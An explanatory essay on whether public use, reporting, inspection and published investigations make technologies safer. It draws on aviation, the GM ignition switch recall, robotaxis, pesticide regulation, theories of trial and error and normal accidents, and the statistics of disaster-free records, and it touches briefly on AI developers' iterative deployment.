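# Do technologies grow safer through open exposure to the public? Historical cases and their limits

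## What it means for a technology to be exposed to the public

Open exposure means letting people outside the organisation that develops a technology use it, inspect it, report on it or read about its failures. Many people believe that technologies grow safer this way. In their account, aeroplanes, medicines and software entered public use with faults, and makers fixed them after people ran into them. This process is trial and error, which means putting something into use, observing what goes wrong, correcting it and repeating. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulates hazards such as toxic chemicals and nuclear power, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) report that social scientists generally consider trial and error necessary for decisions about complex problems, because planning cannot remove the uncertainty at the outset.

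Aviation is the usual example. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, a Gizmodo article by an air-safety researcher, describes each accident and death as a moment for reflection and learning. In *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, Bauranov (2026), a consultant who used to research aviation safety, writes that the industry's safety advanced "one catastrophe at a time". If he is right, learning this way is a problem for any technology whose first catastrophe would be too large to accept as a lesson.

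The question matters now because some AI developers defend early release as a safety measure. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI describes its policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems to users so that lessons from one make the next safer. It holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

### Four channels

The phrase "open exposure" runs together four channels through which outsiders might make a technology safer, and they work quite differently.

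The plainest form of exposure is public use. Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, now encounter weather, roadworks and erratic pedestrians on ordinary streets, and Waymo, the largest US operator, had logged 200 million miles by February 2026. But only those watching learn from this use, and other companies may learn nothing. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The car ran her over, failed to detect her underneath, and dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Bauranov recounts that eight months later a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, also tried to pull over, and pushed the barrier along the side of five parked vehicles.

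Reports from users and operators are a second channel. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew in the United States have reported unsafe events to a system that NASA runs. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* page gives a total of more than 2 million reports.

A technology is also exposed when outsiders with no stake in it take it apart and inspect it. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer dismantled ignition switches from GM cars, compared them, and found that the company had changed the part without changing its number.

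The fourth channel is published investigation of failures. After the football coach Knute Rockne died in a 1931 air crash, public grief forced the US Department of Commerce to release all its accident reports for the first time. Publication lets others learn from an accident they did not have. Investigators established that icing had disabled the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and that the pilots had then held the aircraft in a stall. In response, Airbus replaced the sensors on all its A330s and A340s, other manufacturers tested theirs, and regulators made airline pilots around the world train for high-altitude stalls.

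A field can have some of these channels and lack others. US airlines have public crash reports and also confidential staff reports, which NASA's analysts share only after removing the names. The reporting seems to depend on confidentiality, since a scheme that the aviation regulator ran itself in 1975 had received no reports after six months, according to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. Robotaxis get a great deal of public use but little exposure through the other channels. Operators publish limited accounts of their accidents, Tesla's incident summaries in the federal database are redacted, and staff have no confidential, non-punitive way to report a close call.

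The claim that exposure makes a technology safer is incomplete unless the kind of exposure is specified. A city that licenses more robotaxis, for example, increases public use but may not increase any other kind of exposure.

### One error, followed from the key to the recall

Feedback is the process by which someone who can correct an error in a design or policy learns of it. First, harm has to occur. Then someone has to notice it and trace it to its cause, the finding has to reach a person able to act, and that person has to correct the fault in the units already in use. The GM ignition switch case went through all of these steps and is unusually well documented.

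The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a driver's knee could move the key from Run to Accessory. This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and kept the front airbags from deploying in a crash. GM's engineers knew the switch turned too easily before production began in 2002. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, a prototype tested below the company's own specification, and the engineer in charge approved the part anyway.

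Customers noticed almost at once that the cars stalled. In June 2003 the owner of an Ion with 3,474 miles on it reported under warranty that the car had shut off after the key was bumped. Congressional staff later counted more than 130 similar warranty claims over the following decade, according to the record of an April 2014 hearing (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2015). Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM had commissioned to investigate, told the Senate that engineers looking into the problem in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that a key in Accessory disabled the airbags (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). They therefore treated the stalls as an inconvenience and asked whether a fix was worth the money. They turned down a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, and the company told dealers to suggest that drivers take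 heavy things off their key rings.

The airbag failures came to notice separately. In 2007 the head of the defects assessment division at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, proposed investigating the Cobalt. An internal presentation listed 29 crashes and four deaths. The agency declined to investigate, both then and in 2010. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) describes a state trooper's report, which the agency had on file by 2007, that linked the airbag failures to the ignition switch. The officials who could order an inquiry did not follow it up.

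GM took longer to trace the fault, partly because someone had hidden the evidence. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stiffer one but kept the old part number. This puzzled investigators, because the airbag problems stopped after model year 2007 although records showed the same switch. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that the engineer denied making a change when asked in 2009. The plaintiff's expert finally settled the matter by opening the switches.

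By spring 2012, before the expert's discovery, some GM staff, including supervisors and lawyers, knew that the switch could stop airbags from deploying. The law required the company to report such a defect within five days, but it did not tell the regulator until February 2014.

The cars already on the road were fixed last. The stiffer switch of 2006 protected only people who bought new cars. The recall began with about 700,000 vehicles and grew to 2.59 million, according to Bloomberg's *GM to pay $900 million after probe into faulty ignition* (2015). Even a recall depends on owners bringing their cars in. For recalls that major manufacturers issued between 2018 and 2022, NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives a combined repair rate of 62.1%, measured at the fifth quarterly report after a remedy became available. More than a third of the cars therefore had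 no repair on record over a year after the fix existed.

By September 2015, GM had acknowledged 15 deaths linked to the ignition switch, while Bloomberg reported at least 124 that month. The gap illustrates how even counting the harm depends on someone tracing each crash to its cause.

### Rates and near misses

A count of accidents means little until someone divides it by the amount of use. A restaurant cook who burns a hand twice a year may be more careful than a home cook who does it once, because the restaurant cook handles hot pans all day. Dividing gives a rate, and the amount of use is its denominator: flights for an airline, doses for a medicine, users for a piece of software. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, compared with Waymo's two deaths, but Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles. Per 100 million miles, the national figure for 2025 was 1.1 deaths and Waymo's was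 1. Bauranov calls this somewhat better than human drivers. The margin is thin, because human drivers would have produced about 2.2 deaths over Waymo's distance, and one more fatal crash would have put Waymo behind.

A large denominator can also make a real danger look small. At the 2014 hearing a congressman asked why the regulator had not acted on more than 260 complaints, over eleven years, of GM cars switching themselves off. David Friedman, its acting head, answered that, given how many Cobalts were on the road, this was not a very large number compared with stall complaints about other vehicles. He was right that the rate was low. It comes to about one complaint per 10,000 of the 2.59 million cars that GM eventually recalled, and an agency that investigated every problem reported that rarely would have time for little else. But the most revealing cases were the few severe crashes in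 which an airbag should have fired and did not, and dividing those by all the cars sold gives a rate too small to notice. Friedman himself said that a single case is enough where the defect is clear. Nobody at the agency had read the trooper's explanation and understood it.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a car stalling on an empty road and the driver coasting safely to the shoulder. Near misses are useful because they are usually far more common than accidents, and people can learn some of the same lessons from them without anyone being hurt. Many of the 130 warranty claims about the switch were probably near misses, but nobody at GM recorded them that way because nobody there knew what harm they had nearly caused. Other near misses are never recorded at all. NHTSA requires reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, but not of close calls,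 sensor failures or system shutdowns.

### Slow harm, permanent harm and very large harm

Unlike the ignition switch, which did its damage in seconds, some hazards have latency, a gap between exposure and the appearance of harm. Somebody who smokes at twenty may feel fine for decades and fall ill at sixty. Morone and Woodhouse note that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and that evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. People go on being exposed during the gap, and a clean record in that time does not show that a technology is safe. Morone and Woodhouse thought that the United States had a surprisingly good record on health and safety, but they listed among the possible explanations that cancers from chemicals of the previous twenty years might still appear.

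Harm is irreversible when later correction cannot undo it, regardless of its size. Deleting the only copy of a photograph is irreversible but, for most people, minor. Morone and Woodhouse give more serious examples: a polluted aquifer that needs centuries to regenerate, or the extinction of a species that a food chain depends on.

Catastrophic harm is harm so large that a single occurrence is unacceptable, whatever people learn from it. For a family without insurance, a fire that destroys their house is catastrophic even if they could rebuild after twenty years of saving. The 1984 leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, was catastrophic on the scale of a society, killing several thousand people and injuring nearly two hundred thousand. The 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident ruined the plant's owner financially but was not catastrophic for the public, since residents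 within fifty miles received, on average, a radiation dose of less than 1% of what they get from natural sources in a year.

Societies have learned from car crashes for a century, even though every fatal crash is irreversible for the person who dies. They tolerate this, rightly or wrongly, because each crash harms few people and the next design can be better. So societies do accept learning about some irreversible hazards by experience, though people often treat irreversibility as a reason to forbid it. Learning this way is harder to justify when one failure could harm many people, especially if the harm is also permanent or slow to appear.

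### Telling exposure apart from engineering and law

When a field's accident rate falls after it opens itself to the public, other things have usually changed in the same years. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, which introduced pilot licences and aircraft certificates. The government began publishing accident reports in 1931. Aircraft were also improving, and accident rates dropped sharply during the 1930s. We can't separate the effect of publication from the effects of the Act or better aeroplanes using this sequence alone. Bauranov credits learning across the industry for the long improvement, but he offers a chronology, much of which luck or engineering could also explain.

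Law is also hard to treat as a rival explanation to exposure, because accidents sometimes lead to new laws. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and the shock led to the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. If exposure works by prompting legislation, then treating exposure and stricter law as competing explanations counts one cause as two. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 is at least in part a counterexample, because aircraft manufacturers pushed for it to win customers' trust in flying.

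Better evidence would trace a specific fix back to something that outsiders saw and the maker had missed or could not have found by testing. The GM ignition switch only partly meets this standard. GM's engineers had measured the switch's weak resistance before the company sold any of the cars, but public use revealed that this flaw could disable the airbags. A careful look at the company's own wiring should have revealed that too. The case is therefore good evidence that outsiders can catch what a careless firm lets through, but it does little to show that the problem could only have been found through public use.

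A comparison that holds everything else constant would be stronger. Cobalts built before and after the hidden change, for example, were mechanically similar and ran on the same roads, but their accident data differed markedly, which pointed to the changed part. The equivalent test for exposure would compare two similar groups of products, only one of which gained, say, a reporting system, or one industry before and after it began publishing investigations, with design and law unchanged. Such comparisons are rarely available in the historical record.

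If published failures teach an industry, the same failure should become rarer at companies that have not yet had it. Using NHTSA's incident database, Bauranov finds that in the two years after the Cruise accident, robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. That counts against the idea that use and publicity are enough on their own to make a technology safer. But he reports incidents without a rate, so the risk per mile could have fallen even as a growing fleet repeated the failure.

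The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025), a version of the essay that Gizmodo ran, describes how airlines, unions and government formed a team in 1997 to search shared data and user reports for hazards before they caused crashes. If most of the later safety gains came from that work, people learned less from crashes than the popular account suggests, and the reporting system deserves credit that usually goes to public use.

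## The case for trial and error and the conditions it needs

Airlines may have learned more from shared reports than from crashes, but there was nothing to report until people flew the aeroplanes. Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, built a general theory of safety on that point. He gave an early version in a letter to *American Scientist* on 1 April 1979, four days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. The accident seemed to refute his earlier article arguing that "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", but Wildavsky (1979) denied this in *Trial Without Error*.

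### Wildavsky's argument

Scientists drop theories that predict wrongly, voters remove officials who fail, and engineers find out what is wrong with a machine by running it. Wildavsky concluded that "without error there is no learning". He used the term "trial without error" for a rule that allows only trials guaranteed against error. Such a rule therefore prevents learning, and it also blocks anything new, since nobody knows beforehand how a new thing will turn out. He thought the steam engine would never have survived it.

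The argument also depends on time. First models are unreliable, and the pioneers who use them bear the consequences. As experience builds up, makers remove faults, and later users share the burden of finding the rest. If the process stops early, most of the errors remain. This argument is convincing where people go on using the early version. But a technology that a government bans outright harms nobody, and the loss is whatever safer or richer world it might have led to, which is much harder to measure.

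Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing a harm before it happens, from resilience, which means being able to recover from the unexpected. He wanted a balance of the two but leaned towards resilience, because the harms people can imagine are endless and guarding against all of them costs more and more. Eventually only large organisations can afford to try anything. They tend to respond to surprises slowly and all in the same way, and they have already spent their spare resources on prevention. So he expected a society that tries to prevent every harm to have fewer but worse accidents. In the letter, he gives reasons for this prediction but no cases.

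Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, the book he published in 1988, extended the theory to the ways that human bodies, plants and insects deal with danger. The sociologist James Short reviewed it at length. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, lists three premises behind the preference for resilience:

- Nobody can be certain what a change will do.
- Safety and harm come from the same acts and objects, so a rule that removes one tends to remove some of the other.
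- A whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks, and some of the parts fail. Wildavsky called this the rule of sacrifice.

From these he concluded that anticipation is the better choice only when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. For example, a town on a river that floods every spring should build a levee. If either kind of knowledge is missing, he thought the town should spend its money on general capacity that it could use against whatever dangers arise.

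In the book he accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In the 1979 letter he said that a resilient energy policy would still guard against the most likely or most dangerous events, and that he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the industry. People who cite him in favour of unrestricted release tend to omit these concessions.

Of the three premises, the argument depends most on the rule of sacrifice. If one restaurant poisons its customers and closes, the other restaurants in the city can learn from it and the city's food gets safer. This requires that the failed restaurant doesn't bring down the rest, and that the others can find out what went wrong. Wildavsky recognized the first requirement when he wrote that backups protect a system only while they fail independently of the part they back up. Some hazards don't meet this requirement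 at all. A gas that thins the ozone layer affects everyone through the same atmosphere, so there is no separate part to sacrifice.

Short objects mainly that the theory assumes a company's short-term interest is compatible with the kind of trial and error that improves safety. He says this assumption has rarely stood up to empirical study. GM's refusal to spend less than a dollar a car on its ignition key illustrates his concern. The people harmed by the errors are also often not the ones who benefit from the trials. Wildavsky gives this little weight because he adds up benefits and harms across the whole of society.

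Wildavsky also reasoned that, since society gets safer while new hazards keep arriving, new things must do more good than harm. Short replies that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and that governments' monitoring of public health deserves some of the credit. Short's reply seems right. The long improvement in health happened alongside both trial and error and a great deal of anticipation, so it can't show which of them produced it. Rothenberg (1993), in *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety*, examined Wildavsky's claims about wealth, health and competitive markets, and was sceptical that less regulation would make people safer.

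These replies weaken Wildavsky's proposal to leave more of the search for safety to markets, but they do much less to weaken his premise that new things contain faults nobody will find without trying them out.

### The Wright brothers' precautions

If people must make errors to learn, they can still try to make less harmful ones. *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, an article in The Roots of Progress by Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, gives an example. Otto Lilienthal made many successful glider flights before the Wright brothers, then lost control of one and broke his neck. The Wrights decided to solve the problem of control first. If the engine failed on a controllable machine, it would descend slowly and land safely.

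The Wright brothers spent years on gliders before adding a motor. Sometimes they stood on the ground and flew the glider like a kite. When they went up in it, they stayed fairly low, over the soft sand at Kitty Hawk. They found that the published tables of aerodynamic data were wrong, and built a wind tunnel to make their own measurements. Their better-funded rival Samuel Langley put power before control, and his aircraft crashed into the Potomac on its last attempt.

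The Wrights' precautions made errors less harmful while letting the brothers learn most of what they could from them. A glider that tips over on the end of a rope shows much the same fault as one that tips over with a man aboard. Crawford thinks the brothers couldn't have solved the control problem without trial and error, because no theory was good enough to guide them. But this phase involved very little open exposure. Outsiders didn't use the glider, and nothing in Crawford's account suggests that their reports improved it. The public stage came later and was still dangerous. Orville crashed at an early demonstration, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge.

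Crawford doesn't claim that the pattern transfers to other fields, and he gives a good reason for doubt. Everyone knew that falling out of the sky was dangerous, so aviators could take precautions such as flying over sand. But early X-ray technicians didn't know that X-rays were harmful. They calibrated their machines with bare hands, and many later needed amputations.

### Four features that defeat trial and error, and five strategies

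Morone and Woodhouse thank Wildavsky in their preface for his help, but they started from a more pessimistic position. Morone and Woodhouse expected trial and error to work badly for environmental hazards, for four reasons:

- Some trials cover very large areas, even the whole globe, so an error can hurt huge numbers of people at once.
- Some effects are partly or wholly irreversible.
- Feedback can arrive so late that people don't know for years that a problem exists.
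- There are too many possible hazards to watch. The United States had more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use when they wrote.

Pesticides have all four features to some degree, but Morone and Woodhouse were surprised by how well trial and error had worked. In the 1870s beekeepers noticed that the new sprays were killing their bees. Orchard owners cared because their crops needed the bees. Entomologists put a net over a tree with bees inside and sprayed it as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over, and orchardists quickly followed the advice.

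Safety improved more slowly when the people harmed were strangers to the producers. In 1919 Boston's health department began seizing apples and pears from the western states, some with more than twenty times the arsenic residue accepted in world trade. The federal Bureau of Chemistry spent a decade trying to educate growers, with little success. In late 1925 a British family fell ill from arsenic on American apples. British newspapers ran nearly a thousand articles, editorials and cartoons in a few months, and the government threatened to ban all American produce. American shippers then limited the arsenic on fruit for export. Fruit sold in the United States also improved, but more gradually, and the farm lobby in Congress kept its residues above the British limit. Everyone had the same information about arsenic, but only the British government had both the power to hurt the growers' business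 and a motive to use it.

Morone and Woodhouse conclude that the delay between trial and feedback slowed learning but didn't prevent it. They point out that later pesticides break down sooner in the environment, and that Americans' expected daily intake of one of them, malathion, was under 1% of the accepted limit, whereas DDT and similar residues had come uncomfortably close to the limit in 1970. That is real progress if the official limits can be trusted, and not everyone trusted them. It also doesn't show that waiting for harm was a good method, because earlier testing might have found some of the same problems with fewer sick farm workers.

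From this and their other cases they draw two conditions for ordinary trial and error. The effects of an error must be bearable, and intelligible feedback must arrive fairly promptly. If a problem doesn't meet these conditions, they advise changing the problem until it does:

- If errors would be severe, protect people against the worst consequences first and then proceed by trial and error.
- If feedback is slow, try several alternatives at once. The Manhattan Project had no time to test one way of enriching uranium, wait, and move on to the next, so it pursued several together.
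- If causes are hard to untangle, run pilot programmes that control some of the other influences.

These remedies belong to a wider scheme of five strategies, parts of which Morone and Woodhouse found regulators already using. Regulators protect against the possible hazard, err on the side of caution, test risks in advance where they can, set priorities among the many things they could test or watch, and learn from experience, tightening or loosening the original precautions as they do. Research on gene splicing in the 1970s came closest to using the whole scheme.

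Morone and Woodhouse disagree with Wildavsky less than they seem to. He also wanted society to guard against the worst dangers, and they also think that errors are unavoidable. They add that regulators can partly choose how large the errors will be. But the first step in their scheme works only if someone has thought of the hazard. Nobody suspected at first that chemicals in aerosol cans could damage the atmosphere, so nobody contained them. Morone and Woodhouse also concede that chemical plants abroad had largely escaped attention until the Bhopal disaster, and that it shouldn't have taken a catastrophe to reveal so large a category of hazard.

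### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a regulator who learns of an error may be too late to correct it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, made this problem central to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 anyone could have altered its design and use, but no one could foresee air pollution or leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see these effects, but other technologies had come to depend on the car and it was very hard to change.

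Because of this dilemma, feedback needs to arrive before a technology is widely adopted. Public use reveals faults, but it also brings in owners, suppliers and habits that make the faults harder to fix. If a car's faults take ten years to emerge and adoption takes two, most of the cars will already be on the road when the faults are found.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning those where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and where the mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars quote the dilemma far more often than his remedies for it. Those remedies included keeping several technical options open and favouring many small units over a few very large ones. This advice is close to Wildavsky's case for a varied energy supply.

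Croy accepts that correctable decisions are valuable but doubts that Collingridge's advice to favor them is usable. Flexibility costs money, so a developer has to decide how much of it to buy. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, or the cost of the pollution itself. If the future is as unpredictable as Collingridge says, developers can't apply his rule, and the mistakes it guards against may turn out to be trivial. Croy proposes, more modestly, that at least some of the options under development be correctable.

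Another reply disputes the premise that a new technology brings unknown risks. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that many innovations cause harm through familiar mechanisms. A new engine, for example, may emit gases that chemists already understand. According to the article, most successes in controlling environmental, health and safety risks in recent decades involved familiar mechanisms like these. Regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the roads and controlled their emissions later.

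The article limits its claim in two ways. Catching up counts as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly in the meantime. And control has been harder where the mechanism of harm was new, where the risk depended on how people reacted to the technology, or where the technology was a loosely defined set of capabilities that spread widely. Collingridge's dilemma therefore seems to describe some technologies very well and others hardly at all, and the novelty of the harm is a better guide to which ones it fits than the novelty of the product.

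### Whether organisations can learn

The argument so far has assumed that people who receive information about an error will learn the right lesson from it. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to doubt this in *Normal Accidents* (1984). PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for people who work on patient safety, explains that he blamed accidents on two properties of some systems, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers and operators didn't foresee. For example, a fire alarm might cut the electricity in a building, and with it the pump that feeds the sprinklers. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A journey with a ten-minute connection is tightly coupled, and allowing a free day in between would loosen the coupling.

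Perrow thought that a system with both properties would sooner or later have a major accident, whatever safety measures people added. If he was right, learning from accidents can reduce the risk only so far, because each accident arises from a new combination of small failures and preventing that combination leaves many others possible. The fix may also add a part that other parts can interact with.

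A group at Berkeley that included the political scientist Todd LaPorte noticed that some dangerous organisations did much better than this would suggest. They studied air traffic control, electricity grids and US Navy aircraft carriers, and their work became known as high-reliability theory. They were also reluctant to follow Wildavsky, because these organisations couldn't risk the errors he wanted people to learn from. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists what such organisations are supposed to have in common, including backup channels, authority for the people closest to the danger, constant training, and learning from near misses and simulated failures. This moves trial and error to places where errors do little harm, much as the Wrights did.

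It is unclear how far the lesson extends. The Berkeley group picked organisations with good records, so it is hard to say whether the features they shared produced those records or were also present in organisations that failed. Morone and Woodhouse consider air traffic control an exception, because its managers have nearly complete information and only a limited number of things can go wrong. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also consider the group's conclusions of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

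The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety*, his 1993 study of how the US military handled nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear detonation, which seems to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found enough close calls to side largely with Perrow. He was especially doubtful that organisations learn well from near-accidents. The causes are usually ambiguous, so leaders can settle on an explanation that suits them, and inquiries often protect powerful people from blame. Junior staff who expect punishment don't report what happened, and secrecy stops units from learning what others have found.

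Openness would reduce the secrecy but could make people less willing to report problems. Morone and Woodhouse found that many people in the American nuclear industry were afraid to propose safety improvements. They expected opponents to treat any proposal as proof that existing reactors were unsafe, and regulators to demand expensive changes to all of them. NASA's reporting system for pilots solves this problem by removing names. A field can therefore be so exposed to its critics that its own staff can't speak freely, and publishing more wouldn't fix that.

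### Errors that nobody survives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most sweeping objection in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argued that trial and error can't work for such risks because there is no chance to learn from the error, so people have to foresee the danger and act first. He added that humanity's instincts and institutions for dealing with risk developed around hazards such as wild animals and car accidents, which hurt some people and let others learn from what happened.

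Wildavsky died in 1993, but his 1979 letter contains two possible replies to Bostrom. The first is that assessors who have already weighted each outcome by how awful it is count the awfulness twice if they then choose the cautious course. This doesn't answer Bostrom, whose point is that the information never arrives, however anyone weights the outcome. The second reply is better. If experience is unsafe, only theory is left, and theory can supply endless imaginable disasters. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument still needs a way to decide which of them to spend money on preventing.

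Bostrom's premise is close to true by definition, since an event with no survivors leaves no one to learn from it. But people can still learn from smaller events that resemble it, and how much they can learn depends on the hazard. A hospital that has dealt with a small outbreak of a disease is better prepared for a large one. A rope, however, may hold every load up to the one that snaps it, with little warning beforehand. The simulators and pilot programmes that Morone and Woodhouse recommend are likewise useful only if the small version fails in the way the large one would.

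### Conditions under which feedback corrects a technology

These writers want different policies, but they rely on many of the same facts about errors. Public use corrects a technology to the extent that the seven conditions below hold. Each condition can be partly met, and designers and regulators can improve some of them.

1. **People can see the harm.** Arsenic sometimes left a visible residue on fruit, so shoppers complained about it. Nobody could see DDT in a robin's eggs without a laboratory.

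2. **Someone can trace the harm to its cause.** The pesticide EDB caused cancer in animals at high doses. Morone and Woodhouse doubted that anyone could establish its effect on people, because those with low exposures might have met many other possible causes of cancer at the same time.

3. **The feedback arrives quickly compared with adoption.** Farmers learned fast when DDT stopped working, since houseflies in Sweden were resistant to it within two years of its introduction. The evidence that it harmed wildlife took much longer, and by then it was in use across the world.

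4. **The harm stays within bounds.** In 1974 US regulators approved the pesticide leptophos despite evidence that it damaged nerves. Workers at the Texas factory that made it fell ill, and the regulators quickly withdrew approval once the press reported it. It was a bad mistake, but the illness that exposed it appeared in one workforce.

5. **The report reaches someone with the power and the motive to act.** About eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had a similar problem to the one that set it off. The regulator received the information, but it apparently disappeared among the thousands of reports that arrived each year.

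6. **Someone can fix what is already in use.** A carmaker can recall a switch. Farmers stopped using arsenic sprays, but the arsenic stayed in the soil of some rice-growing areas of the Mississippi Valley, where it went on damaging crops.

7. **The failure says something about the next version.** American utilities bought reactors of several types and generations from different makers, partly customised for each site, so a flaw in one often revealed little about the others. France came close to having a single standard design, which made each lesson much easier to reuse. The same applies over time, because a new model that works differently from the last one can fail in ways that its predecessor's record doesn't reveal.

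## What a record without disasters can and cannot show

The seven conditions concern technologies that have already failed. But people often defend a technology by pointing out that it hasn't failed. They may note that a surgeon has done an operation 200 times without a death, or that a reactor has run for thirty years without a serious leak. Such records are evidence, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how strong that evidence is.

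### The rule of three

Suppose every use of a technology carries the same unknown chance p of disaster, and one use doesn't affect the next. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at luck of 5% and look for the value of p at which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

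Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the risk were higher than that, the chance of seeing no disasters would have been less than 5%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule of three to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for records of more than about 30 cases. They wanted surgeons to remember it when reading of an operation with no complications, or when they had not yet had a disaster themselves. If 10,000 patients take a new medicine and none suffers liver failure, the risk could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that risk, ten million later patients could suffer 3,000 cases, so the size of a drug trial limits what it can find. For a plant that has run for thirty years without a disaster, the equation allows a yearly risk of up to 9.5%, or roughly one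 disaster a decade.

That figure is a ceiling. The true risk may be far lower, but the record can't show how much lower. A plant that has a disaster once in 1,000 years on average has a 97% chance (0.999^30) of going thirty years without one. For a plant ten times safer, the chance is 99.7%. Thirty years without a disaster is therefore good evidence that a plant doesn't average one every five years, but almost no evidence about which of these two plants it is. Pooling records helps, since a hundred plants with thirty disaster-free years each bring the ceiling down to 0.1% a year, but only if the plants have similar risks.

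Engineers usually know things about a technology that its record doesn't show. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including that knowledge in the calculation as a prior, a judgement about how likely each level of risk is before anyone looks at the record. It also warns that a deliberately cautious upper limit can backfire when used in a later decision. One way this happens, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, is that the pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. Suppose a machine has ten essential parts, and all ten have worked in 1,000 trial runs of the whole machine. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% for each part's failure rate, and adding these limits gives 3% for the machine. Applying the rule directly to the machine's 1,000 runs gives 0.3%.

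### Proving a car safe by driving it

By 2016 the cars in Google's driverless fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, used the same equation as above to calculate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

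This is the easy case, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. If the cars are 20% safer than people, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they are only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion, even though that smaller improvement could still save many lives across a whole country.

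Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended simulation, tests of difficult scenarios, pilot studies, and rules that regulators revise on a schedule as they learn more. They expected some uncertainty to remain even with these measures.

Public use has since supplied some of the miles. Waymo's 200 million exceed the 161 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for detecting a 20% improvement in reported injuries, so wide public use now makes it possible to detect an improvement that a test fleet couldn't. The miles are still too few to establish whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. With two deaths instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 6.3, which gives a ceiling of roughly 3.1 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the national rate. The record is also compatible with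 Waymo being several times safer than human drivers. The calculation also treats the software as a single driver, although it changed during those miles.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's essential systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in any given system, and each aircraft has many of them.

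Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot confirm extremely high reliability in software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reasoned that if someone starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for some period without failing, the odds are even that it will run for the same period again. Anyone who wants even odds that a program will run for a billion hours without failing must therefore first watch it run that long, unless they already had good reasons to trust it.

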